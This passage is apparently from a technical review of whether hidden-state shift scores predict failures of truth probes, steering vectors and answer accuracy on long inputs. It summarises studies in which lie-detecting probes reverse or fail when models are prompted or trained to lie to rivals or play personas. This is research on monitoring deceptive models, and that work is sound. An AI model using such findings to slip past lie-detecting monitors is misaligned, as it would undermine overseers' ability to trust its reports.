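| No probe, only the answer's probability | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.10 |

On long answers, the probe was close to useless when its training data came from elsewhere. Long answers averaged 37.5 words and short ones 2.1, so the result is weak evidence about inputs of many thousands of tokens. Answer length also varies with the task and the subject. Linear probes can do about as well as the neural network on unfamiliar tasks, depending on how they are trained. One trained by gradient descent scored 0.26 on a different task, averaged over both models, while one with the exact least-squares solution scored 0.05.

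The study also combined the probe with the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, and set their weights using a shift score, the Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The combination weighted both signals equally for the closest inputs and used only the answer's probability for inputs beyond the median training distance. On short answers with Llama, after training on nine other datasets, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the probe alone and 0.57 for the probability alone.

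In the three remaining settings, the combination scored the same as the probability alone for both models. This suggests that almost every test input lay beyond the median distance, so the score detected the shift but did not show how large it was. The combination's benefit also depended on having a good alternative to fall back on. Long answers had none, and there the combination reduced Llama's score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20 and Gemma's from 0.32 to 0.03. Probes trained on Mahalanobis distances instead of hidden states were also weaker. With Llama, one such probe scored 0.30 on short answers and 0.14 on long ones, even when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

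How badly a probe fails also depends on how answers are judged. For training, the researchers mainly used AlignScore, a model that estimates whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference. On PubmedQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, Llama's probe scored 0.39 after training on the same dataset and 0.04 after training on the nine others. When GPT-5 judged the same answers, the probes scored 0.36 and 0.32, so the drop almost disappeared.

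Training with GPT-5's judgements as well gave scores of 0.69 and 0.31. But the first of these probes, which was trained on PubmedQA itself, scored −0.08 when graded with AlignScore. The two metrics evidently measure different things on long answers, and it is not obvious which is right. On long summaries from another dataset, AlignScore agreed only weakly with one researcher's preferences, with a Somers' D of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1 (50 pairs, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.56).

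This complicates any forecast from hidden states. A shift score has one value for a given test set and reference set, but here the drop in accuracy it is supposed to predict is 0.35 by one metric and 0.04 by the other. An analyst has to decide what counts as a correct answer before testing whether the score predicts the drop.

### What a refit probe can show

The study on uncertainty also shows how a refit probe helps diagnose such failures. The researchers reduced the hidden states to two dimensions with partial least squares, a linear method that finds the directions most related to the label. They then correlated its predictions with AlignScore on held-out answers.

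| Test dataset | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on nine other datasets | Fitted on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (short answers) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubmedQA (long answers) | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The hidden states for PubmedQA therefore contain some linearly readable information about AlignScore, but directions learned on other data do not capture it. The correlation of 0.35 is modest and may partly reflect style, because PubmedQA includes bare yes/no answers that tend to have low AlignScores. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that decide when to speak in a group conversation. A probe trained on three-line contexts was near chance on complete conversations. When the researchers repeated their analysis on the complete conversations, the decision was again much easier to read after the model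 had reasoned about it.

If a refit probe succeeds, some feature of the new hidden states correlates with the label, but it may not be the intended feature. If every harmful document in a set of long inputs is code and every benign one is a contract, the probe could succeed by detecting code. A linear probe can also separate 22 examples in thousands of dimensions whatever their labels are, so refitting a probe at the end of the chakras conversation would take many more topic questions, with some held out for testing.

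The failure of a refitted probe can also wrongly suggest that a prompt has reversed the model's representation of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Using 14 versions of the prompt with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu refitted a truth probe on the ally trials of each version and tested it on the rival trials. The AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas a single frozen probe, fitted on a separate reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same rival trials.

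For one prompt, the frozen and refit probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs on rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080, respectively. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task requires are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of them a probe will track. The refit probe is sometimes better. When Jayabahu moved probes to a version of the game where the model has to infer the bit, one frozen direction fell to 0.282 while refit probes reached 1.000. It is sensible to report both results, and to refit on examples where the intended label and its likely substitutes differ.

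### Role, expected answer or factuality

The same ambiguity supports a reply to Lampinen and colleagues. The direction may always have represented the answer that the situation called for, rather than factuality, and the conversation changed that answer. Jayabahu reports a probe that tracked the required answer instead of the truth. In Gemma-2-9B, after training that rewarded lying to rivals, a truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Since the required answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, the same scores have an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth. However, they also had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, they may have detected a retained copy of it.

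This reply is convincing for the original opposite-day probe, but less so for the refitted one, whose training data included cases where the factual answer and the expected answer differed. Even with those data, a probe could fit both conditions by tracking what the current speaker takes to be true, because someone who plays along with opposite day still knows the real answer and says the reverse. In the chakras conversation, however, the speaker takes false claims to be true. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the representations follow the role the model is playing. The swings during the argument fit this explanation well.

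At least one probe still works during role-play, though. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can tell true from false answers when both are given under the same persona prompt, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, several earlier probes scored below chance, including one with an AUROC of 0.328, while a new probe scored 0.976. The new probe never fell below 0.900 on any of three models, including Gemma 3 27B. Its training data, like those of the refitted Gemma probe, include questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer.

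Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, with the persona set by a system prompt. Their training data also contained negated statements, and they read the hidden state at the end of the reply instead of at the answer. Any of these differences might explain why their probe kept working when the earlier one reversed. Running their probe at the end of the chakras conversation would directly test whether it also reverses there.

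Some evidence suggests that models represent whether a claim is true separately from whether people believed it. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), the direction that separates falsehoods people believed in a given era from other falsehoods is nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. If that holds in long conversations, better training data might yield a truth probe that is unaffected by the role a model is playing.

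The reply therefore matters more for how to fix the probe than for whether a shift score can predict its failure. If the direction followed the speaker's role all along, the probe never reliably detected false answers, and short tests failed to reveal this because role and fact agreed in them. The hidden states may then have moved no further than they do in any other role-play, including one where the character is right. A score that measures only the size of the movement would not distinguish a role-play where the character is wrong from one where the character is right.

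## Predicting when a steering vector stops working

A probe only reads a hidden state, but a steering vector changes it and depends on later layers to turn that change into behaviour. The vector's effect can therefore weaken or reverse when the hidden states have barely shifted, or persist when they have shifted a lot.

### Why the effect depends on context

Let F(h) be a number that describes the model's output when the state at the steered layer is h. In a multiple-choice test, F could be the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the answer that shows a trait, minus the logit of the other answer. For a small strength α,

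F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α v·g(h),

where the gradient g(h) lists how fast F changes with each coordinate of h. The steering effect is therefore about α v·g(h). Since α and v are fixed, the effect changes with context only if g does, and a shift score measures h without measuring g.

Suppose h has two coordinates, F(h) = h₁h₂ and v = (1, 0). The effect is then exactly αh₂. A long context that moves the state from (0, 1) to (5, 1) leaves the effect unchanged, while a smaller shift from (0, 1) to (0, −1) reverses it. Something similar presumably happened in the chakras conversation, where the vector for "Yes" made "No" more likely.

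One thing that changes g is the norm of h. Transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard length before the next layer reads it. If the output depended only on the direction of h, as in F(h) = u·h/‖h‖ for some fixed u, the effect would be

α v·g(h) = (α/‖h‖) [u·v − (u·ĥ)(v·ĥ)], with ĥ = h/‖h‖.

Doubling the state's norm would roughly halve the effect of a fixed steering vector. A vector of length 10 at right angles to a state of norm 50 turns it by 11 degrees, but it turns a state of norm 100 by only 6. The norm ratio, the simplest shift score, could forecast this kind of failure. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* and *VERS* avoid the problem by adding α‖h‖v̂, where h is the state and v̂ is the steering vector v scaled to length 1, so the added vector grows in proportion to the state's norm. Under that rule, the norm ratio loses most of its value as a predictor.

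Context can also change g without changing h. The layers above the steered one attend to the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so F depends on the attention cache as well as on h. Two contexts could give the current token the same state at layer 12 but leave different keys and values in the layers above. A shift score at layer 12 would be zero, but the vector could still have different effects in the two contexts.

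The approximation breaks down once αv is long enough for g to change between h and h + αv. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found such a limit in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, when they steered models towards personas such as a psychopath. In Llama-3.1-8B, the log-odds of answering in character rose in proportion to α until α reached about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. Much larger values pushed the answers back towards chance, regardless of how many examples of the persona the prompt contained.

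An operator can often measure a steering vector's effect directly by running the same input with and without the vector and comparing F. This requires a rule for recognising the behaviour, but not a set of correct answers. A forecast from a shift score is therefore most useful when judging the behaviour takes a lot of work, as when rating the quality of a long conversation.

### Predictors tested on short inputs

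Most research on predicting steering success has used short multiple-choice questions. In 2024, Tan and colleagues built vectors for 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They added text encouraging or discouraging the trait each vector targeted to the system prompt or the user's message, and tested whether the vectors still worked. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability with the original prompts and with the altered ones was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen.

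A vector that works better than others under one prompt usually does so under another. The correlation doesn't show whether vectors keep their full effect, since it would be perfect even if every vector lost half its strength. On average, steerability was lower with the altered prompts, particularly for Qwen.

Tan and colleagues also tested a predictor that resembles a shift score. For each pair of prompt settings, they measured how much the model's unsteered answers differed, using the average difference in logits. They compared this with relative steerability, which is the steerability in the second setting of a vector built in the first, divided by that of a vector built in the second. The correlation was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so vectors transferred somewhat better between settings where the model already behaved similarly. Squaring these correlations suggests that the predictor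 accounts for about 7% of the variation in ranks for Llama and 21% for Qwen.

That is weak evidence for forecasting, and it concerns a shift in outputs, which depend on later layers as well as on h. Relative steerability can also hide a failure, because if the old and new vectors both lose nearly all their effect, the ratio of their effects may stay close to 1.

Within a dataset, the effect also depended on details unrelated to the trait. Some vectors worked much better when the answer showing the trait was labelled A, others when it was labelled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. A component of v that favours one letter would produce this pattern. Swapping the letters probably changes the hidden states very little, so a whole-space shift score would be unlikely to predict the difference.

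In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for predictors of steering success in the data used to build the vector. They used 250 training pairs from each of 36 datasets and tested the vectors on 500 other questions per dataset with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training pairs predicted which datasets steering would work well on.

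The first property is agreement, the average cosine similarity between v and the activation differences h(x⁺) − h(x⁻) whose mean is v. The second is separation, the gap between positive and negative activations along v, divided by their spread. This is the signal-to-noise ratio from the analysis of MCS, with v as the probe direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, reports statistically significant rank correlations between both properties and the dataset's steerability rank, its average effect and its share of answers that moved the wrong way. A vector therefore tends to steer well if it would make a good probe on its own training data.

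Agreement also determines how long v is, because averaging cancels differences that point in opposite directions. The thesis divides the average length of the individual differences by the length of v. This ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, agreement would be the inverse of the ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least.

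This complicates the result for average effect, because a shorter v shifts activations less at the same α. Low agreement would therefore predict a smaller effect even if the direction were just as good. The share of answers that move the wrong way is better evidence, since to first order it depends on the direction of v and not on its length.

High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering either. The thesis also built vectors from prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. For most datasets, ten such pairs gave a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one built from the full dataset, while the standard prompts needed about 150 pairs. Yet no type of prompt consistently produced vectors that steered better than the others. This is probably because the opposing instructions add the same difference to every pair, which raises agreement whether or not that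 difference controls the behaviour. Long inputs could have the same problem if every pair shares the same document.

Unwanted differences in the training data can also weaken a vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested this with ten concepts by drawing about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The score of a vector based on mean activations fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849. The paper's method keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions where the target concept varies more than other concepts do. The resulting vector scored 0.543 on the same skewed data, with a cosine similarity of 0.071 to the topic direction. If positive examples were systematically longer than negative ones, a vector could pick up a length direction in the same way.

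Agreement and separation help an operator decide which vectors to distrust before deployment. But they describe the training set and don't change with the length of later inputs, so they can't be used to predict when a vector will fail. An analyst could collect new contrastive pairs at each input length and measure their agreement with the old v. This would show whether the behaviour still has the same direction in h, but not how the later layers respond to it.

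### Steering after many examples

Bigelow and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether the effect changes as the context grows. They placed up to 128 question-and-answer examples of a persona before a test question and added a mean-difference vector for the same persona. Their model of the results is

log-odds = aα + b + γNᵏ,

where the log-odds compare answering in character with not doing so, N is the number of examples, and k is less than 1, so each extra example adds less than the one before. The term aα is the first-order steering effect, with the constant a in place of v·g(h). The model therefore assumes that context length does not change the effect of steering on the log-odds.

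The researchers fitted a, b, γ and k separately for each of five personas, then predicted the average probabilities at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

This is good evidence that steering does not lose much of its effect within 128 short examples, probably about 5,000 tokens. But the researchers held out steering strengths, not context lengths, so the test does not show that the model extrapolates to longer prompts. With many examples, the probabilities were also close to 100%, where even a large change in a would be hard to see.

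A steering vector with a constant effect on log-odds can appear to fail when its effect is measured in probabilities. If steering always adds 2 to the log-odds, it raises a probability from 1.8% to 11.9% or from 50% to 88.1%, but from 98.2% only to 99.8%. So if examples in the context have already raised the probability to 98.2%, the vector appears to do almost nothing, although it changes the log-odds as much as before. Tan and colleagues' steerability measure avoids this problem because it uses logits.

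Bigelow and colleagues predicted behaviour without any hidden states from the new inputs. Their forecast had a correlation of 0.98, so a shift score could have added little. But N was unusually informative in their setting because every example encouraged the same persona. In an ordinary long document, a thousand extra tokens might support the behaviour, oppose it or have no bearing on it.

In a smaller exploratory experiment, the researchers recomputed the steering vector with different numbers of examples already in the prompt. The first example substantially increased the vector's norm and sharply reduced its cosine similarity to the vector computed without examples. Further examples changed the vector more slowly. When they scaled all the vectors to the same norm, those computed with examples steered less strongly than the one computed without examples.

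The direction separating positive from negative activations had therefore changed, but replacing the old vector with a newer one did not improve steering. Someone who saw only the fall in cosine similarity might have wrongly concluded that the old vector was out of date. Most of the change came with the first example, when the prompt was still short, so it looks more like a response to having any example than a gradual effect of length.

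### Steering over many turns

Steering can also fail when the model has to continue from its own steered text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested this in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, using five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations. Each method produced 30 conversations, with the same follow-up questions in every one and at most 300 tokens per reply. The researchers chose each method's settings on the first turn and kept them throughout. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent.

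The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three. RepE adds the main direction in which activations for the concept differ from the average activation without it. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each coordinate at several layers, so it is not additive.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
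| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Mean difference | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| System prompt, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering or instruction | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The mean-difference vector kept its effect on the concept, which appeared in about half the replies at both the start and end of the conversation, but the text fell into repetition loops. Under the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but mentioned the concept less often. A score that forecast a fall in v·g(h) would have missed the repetition loops.

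The conversations contained at most 6,000 tokens of replies, far fewer than the long prompts in Google DeepMind's probe experiments. Conversation length alone did not cause the collapse, since unsteered replies remained fluent, and it can't explain why the methods ended anywhere between 2% and 80% after the same number of turns. The choice of direction probably matters, but the steering strength might too, since the researchers tuned it separately for each method.

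The fluency ratings are less certain than the concept ratings. In a separate test on single replies, the judge's fluency scores had a rank correlation of only 0.194 with human raters' scores, partly because the humans gave 77% of replies the top mark. A fall from 65% to 13% with obvious repetition is hard to attribute to a poor judge, but the contrastive covariance method's smaller fall, from 98% to 83%, is less certain.

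The main contrast is *VERS*, whose vector suppressed expressions of doubt as strongly at the fiftieth paragraph as at the first. However, *VERS* steers far fewer tokens than the 20-turn test, which steered every generated token. In one example from the paper, two successive paragraph breaks are 42 tokens apart, so steering at the breaks would affect about 2% of tokens there. Each edit is still large, because at full strength the added vector is as long as the hidden state.

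The way doubt was measured may also partly explain the absence of fading. The researchers counted doubt with a list of 13 English words and phrases, but with the vector at full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems. Any doubt it expressed in Chinese would not have counted. Accuracy on competition problems fell by at least 3 percentage points at every model size, probably because the vector also removed checks that would have corrected mistakes.

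### Drift from the context and drift from the vector

A shift score computed during a steered conversation mixes several causes. The context grows, the steered model writes different words from those it would otherwise have written, and the vector itself moves the hidden states. Suppose that an analyst compares average states at turn 20 with the average μ_short for short, unsteered inputs. Let μ_plain be the average at turn 20 of an unsteered conversation, μ_steered the average in the steered one, and μ_text the average when the model rereads the steered conversation with steering switched off. Then

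μ_steered − μ_short = (μ_plain − μ_short) + (μ_text − μ_plain) + (μ_steered − μ_text).

The first bracket is the drift in an ordinary conversation, the second is the drift caused by the different words, and the third is the drift caused by the edits to the hidden states. Berg and Kaiser isolated the effect of the edits in a similar way, by steering the model only while it reread a fixed text.

If the operator steers at only one layer, the third bracket at that layer is the average of the added vectors. Steering does not change the layers below or the keys and values that the steered layer reads, so with identical text, the state just before the addition is the same whether steering is on or off. Steering leaves lasting traces in the attention cache only in the layers above.

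Reading the state just before the addition removes the vector's direct contribution to the score. But it also misses the cached edits, which can change how the later layers respond, so g can change while h stays the same. A score from a higher layer would include the cached edits, and comparing it with the score for the reread text would show how large they are.

The direct contribution can easily make up most of a raw score. If the *VERS* vector is at right angles to the state, adding it at full strength turns the state by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. An ordinary mean-difference vector at α = 1 is much smaller. In Braun's datasets, it was from half to less than a quarter as long as the typical difference between a positive and a negative example. It could still exceed natural differences at higher strengths.

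Subtracting the unsteered shift score from the steered one does not isolate the vector's contribution, because distances don't add the way vectors do. Suppose context moves the average state by 2 standard deviations along v and steering adds another 2. The squared Mahalanobis distance between the averages is 16, although each change alone would give 4. If context moves the state by 2 in the opposite direction, the two changes cancel and the distance is 0. Subtracting the average states first, and then calculating the distance, avoids this problem.

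To test whether a failure depends on the direction of v, the analyst can add a random vector of the same length at the same tokens. If the text breaks down with v but not with several random vectors, v's length alone does not explain the failure. *VERS* includes controls of this kind. The 20-turn test has an unsteered control but no random-vector control, so it does not show how much of the damage came from the vector's length alone.

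Random vectors may be too weak a control. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and v is typically about 0.016, and a random vector will also have only a small component along the few directions in which hidden states vary most. The later layers may therefore respond weakly when it is added, even though the Mahalanobis distance is very large. A vector for an unrelated concept, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter control.

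Once a model repeats the same sentence, its hidden states will probably look unusual, but by then the steering has already failed. To forecast this collapse, the score would have to come from an earlier turn or from the unsteered conversation, and it would have to remain predictive in a partial correlation that controls for turn number. A whole-space score from the unsteered conversation is the same for every steering vector, so it could not have predicted that one vector in the 20-turn test would end at 80% and another at 2%.

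## Hidden-state drift and worse answers

The last of the four outcomes is the model's own accuracy, without a probe or steering vector. A model computes its answers from its hidden states, so if added text turns a right answer into a wrong one, some hidden state must have changed. But larger changes do not necessarily bring more errors, because adding a relevant document should change the hidden states considerably and improve the answer.

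Several studies nevertheless report that drift and errors occur together. Some vary the amount of text before a question, while others vary the model's training or the number of examples in the context. None used some cases to fit a rule for predicting errors from drift and then tested it on other cases.

### Fifteen rounds of added context

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing growing context. They took questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and added text to each one over 15 rounds. In one version the text was relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors, and in the other it was unrelated to the question. They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

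Their cosine drift is the cosine distance between the last token's final-layer hidden state after each round and its state with no added text. Entropy drift is the increase in the entropy of the attention weights, so it measures how much more widely attention spreads, not how far hidden states move. The table shows both for Llama3-8B with relevant text added, along with the share of answers that the researchers' detectors flagged as hallucinations.

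| Round | Cosine drift | Entropy drift | Flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1925 | 0.6196 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.2394 | 0.9793 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.2347 | 1.1455 | 88% |
| 7 | 0.2232 | 1.2499 | 88% |
| 9 | 0.2218 | 1.3244 | 90% |
| 11 | 0.2185 | 1.3800 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.2116 | 1.4643 | 90% |

In Wei and colleagues' data, cosine drift is higher in round 15 than in round 1, but it peaks in round 3, when the hallucination rate is lowest. The correlation between drift and hallucination rate over the seven rounds compared is −0.76, although the paper concludes that the two rise together and then level off. The hallucination rate barely changes, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that drift prevents hallucination. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per round, in which case the gap between 86% and 90% is two questions.

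The claim also fails in other models. With unrelated text, cosine drift in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.1390 in round 1 to 0.0631 in round 9, while the hallucination rate rose from 90% to 100%. With relevant text, drift in Falcon3-7B fell from 0.3431 in the first round to 0.3072 in the last, while the hallucination rate rose from 82% to 90%.

Entropy drift rises in every round, but nearly all of the rise can be predicted from the round number t. The formula 0.62 + 0.31 ln t reproduces all seven values for Llama3-8B to within 0.03. Logarithmic growth is unsurprising because the maximum entropy of a set of attention weights is the logarithm of the number of tokens. An analyst who already knows the token count would learn very little from this score.

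The hallucination rates themselves may also be unreliable. BERTScore measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer, and in round 15 its average is exactly 0.8228 for Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B and Llama3-8B. Different models should not produce identical averages. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, falls almost in inverse proportion to the round number from round 7 onwards. Both patterns would appear if the scoring had accidentally included the added text along with the answer, because that text is the same for every model and grows each round.

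If so, the detectors were largely scoring the context. One of them flags any name, number or technical term that is absent from the reference answers, and almost any long passage would contain some. In rounds 7 and 15, all ten text-quality and hallucination figures for Llama3-8B are identical to those for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so there may also be a copying error.

Even with reliable labels, a correlation between drift and errors across rounds would be hard to interpret, because each round adds more tokens and, in the relevant version, more false statements, and either could increase both. Comparing questions within one round would be more informative. If the questions whose hidden states moved furthest in round 5 also had the most wrong answers in that round, the number of rounds could not explain the correlation. Controlled studies of input length can go further by holding the question and the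 relevant facts fixed.

### Models with extended context windows

*LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger correlation by comparing models. It investigated why models often get worse at short tasks after developers extend their context windows. Developers usually extend a window by changing the rotary position encoding (RoPE), which represents a token's position as a set of rotation angles, and then training the model on long texts. One method raises a number called the RoPE base, which slows the rotation. Another compresses the position numbers so that long texts fit into the original range.

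The researchers gave the same text to an original model and its extended version and averaged the cosine similarity between matching hidden states over positions and layers. They compared this average with the share of the original's score that the extended model kept on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their 15 extended versions of Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned variant had similarities from 0.856 to 0.946 and kept between 85.6% and 96.1% of the original score.

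In the published values, similarity and retained score have a correlation of 0.95. When each model is left out in turn and its retained score is predicted from a straight line fitted to the other 14, the average error is 0.9 percentage points. Using the average score of the other 14 as the prediction gives an error of 3.1 points. Similarity therefore predicts the loss for an unseen model, at least among close variants of the same original model.

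However, the developer already knows how much the position encoding has changed. Among the six models that the researchers extended in one step by raising the base, those with a higher base always had a lower similarity and a lower score. The researchers extended other models gradually, so one can compare models with the same base to test whether similarity adds information beyond the base.

| RoPE base | One step: similarity | One step: MMLU kept | Gradual: similarity | Gradual: MMLU kept |
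|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁷ | 0.934 | 95.7% | 0.927 | 93.8% |
| 5 × 10⁸ | 0.924 | 94.0% | 0.912 | 93.0% |
| 5 × 10⁹ | 0.915 | 93.2% | 0.901 | 88.3% |

In each row, the gradually extended model has lower similarity and a lower score, so similarity distinguishes models that the base does not. But the gradual models had also trained on two, three and four times as many tokens, respectively. Dong and colleagues found elsewhere that short-task performance recovers early in this kind of training and then declines, so the amount of training might also explain these differences.

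It is also doubtful that the relationship applies to long inputs. Here the model changed while the text stayed the same, so a difference in hidden states is a departure from what a working model computed for that text. When only the text grows, much of the change in hidden states may reflect what the new text says.

### What happens when drift is reduced

If drift causes worse answers, reducing it should improve them. Dong and colleagues tried this by adding two penalties during training. One penalizes hidden states that differ from the original model's on short texts, and a similar one prepares the model for longer positions. The original Llama-3-8B scored 64.8 on MMLU. After its context was extended to 32,000 tokens, it scored 62.6 when trained without the penalties and 64.4 when trained on the same data with them.

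This supports a causal role for drift, but the penalties also train the extended model to copy the original's computations, so they might preserve knowledge directly and reduce drift only as a by-product. More matching was also not always better. Applying the short-text penalty to every layer instead of six selected ones lowered the average on general tests from 67.65 to 66.89, and the score on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, from 84.98 to 81.47.

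Using texts of 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024 for the short-text penalty reduced the RULER score to 75.54 but left the general average almost unchanged at 67.43. The researchers explain that matching hidden states at this length disrupts the information they carry about position beyond the original window. Some departure from the old hidden states therefore seems necessary for handling long texts, so it would be a mistake to treat all drift as damage.

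*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* separates drift in size from drift in direction. Linear attention, the simplest of its models for predicting from tables, stores the labelled rows it has read in a matrix,

S = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ,

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value for row i. In the causal version, each row can attend only to earlier rows, while in the non-causal version every row can attend to the whole set of labelled rows. The researchers trained both on tables of at most 1,000 rows and tested them with up to 128,000. The causal model began to get worse at two to four times the training length, but the non-causal one did not.

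More labelled rows should make prediction easier, so a harder task cannot explain this decline. The researchers confirmed that the extra rows were useful by testing DeltaNet, a related model that can overwrite stored values. When they split the rows into blocks of 3,000 and averaged the predictions from each block, DeltaNet outperformed the non-causal model. It did much worse when it was given all the rows as one long sequence.

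In the causal linear-attention model, the norm of S grew at different rates in different layers. To test whether this caused the failure, the researchers trained new versions that rescaled each layer's S to a learned, constant norm before using it. Performance still fell with length. A score based on the norm would not have detected the failure in these versions, because the norm was constant.

A change in the direction of S accompanied the decline. Its cosine similarity to the 1,000-row matrix for the same table fell most in the causal model's deeper layers and stayed near 1 in the non-causal model. The researchers report no correlation coefficient and did not test what happens when the direction is held constant, so drift may be a by-product of the failure. It could still be a useful warning, but that would depend on whether it appears reliably in other models.

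Directional drift also does not explain how severe the decline is. DeltaNet declined far more sharply than plain linear attention. The researchers traced this to the rate at which DeltaNet overwrites old values, which it learned on short tables and which was too high for long ones. Multiplying the rate by 256/(t + 256) at row t, and training the model with this rule, removed most of the decline. They measured directional drift only in plain linear attention, so it is unclear whether this change also reduced drift in DeltaNet.

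### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

All these comparisons are between groups, such as rounds, models or table sizes. A score that works for groups can be useless for predicting which individual answers will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) give an example in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, using arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced one step in the model's earlier work with a wrong result, then trained a linear probe to tell the corrupted contexts from clean ones. The probe is built the same way as the short-or-long classifier, but it detects corruption instead of length.

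Across four models, one of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, the probe detected corruption with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.997. The researchers then tested, among corrupted contexts only, whether the same probe gave higher scores when the error spoiled the final answer, meaning that the model had solved the clean version but failed the corrupted one. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is close to chance, so the probe's score did not predict whether an error would spoil the answer.

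The estimates for individual models are imprecise. The reported accuracies imply 86 problems per model. The standard models solved only 23–31% of the clean versions, so at most about 27 problems for each could count as spoiled. If ten did, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.10, enough to hide a modest signal. But the AUROC averages 0.50 over the five tests, so a strong signal is unlikely. A probe trained to predict spoiled answers might do better, because the hidden states may contain that information in another direction.

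One intervention had the model redo the previous step whenever the probe fired and replaced the corrupted value with the new result. The share of corrupted problems on which the probe fired fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. In Qwen3-4B, turning on extended reasoning changed the probe's detection AUROC by at most 0.004, while accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. Accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so the corruption was not the only cause.

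*Legible Failures* gets more useful predictions by comparing the hidden state with the answer. Each prompt lists eight entities with an action for each, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one entity's action. A probe learns to read the correct action from the hidden state. On questions the model answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy averaged 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight actions in the prompt.

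The researchers turned this into a warning score, which equals the probe's confidence if the probe and the model choose the same action and the negative of that confidence if they disagree. The score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 in AUROC on average over 16 models (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, with a difference of 0.003. Predictive entropy, which requires only the model's output probabilities, performed about as well as the warning score.

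The next table shows how the advantage over model confidence changed when the researchers froze the probe and varied the interference between the assignments and the question.

| Model | Familiar inputs | New amount of interference | New amount and new distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +0.170 | +0.134 | +0.183 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.206 | +0.108 | +0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.128 | +0.099 | +0.104 |
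| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +0.120 | +0.050 | +0.100 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.018 | +0.085 | −0.149 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | +0.080 | +0.040 | +0.069 |

A new amount of interference reduced the probe's advantage over model confidence in five of the six models. When two things changed at once, the probe became worse than model confidence in OLMoE, where it had barely helped before. The researchers did not calculate a shift score. A score that only flagged unfamiliar inputs would have given the same warning for OLMoE as for the five models where the probe remained useful.

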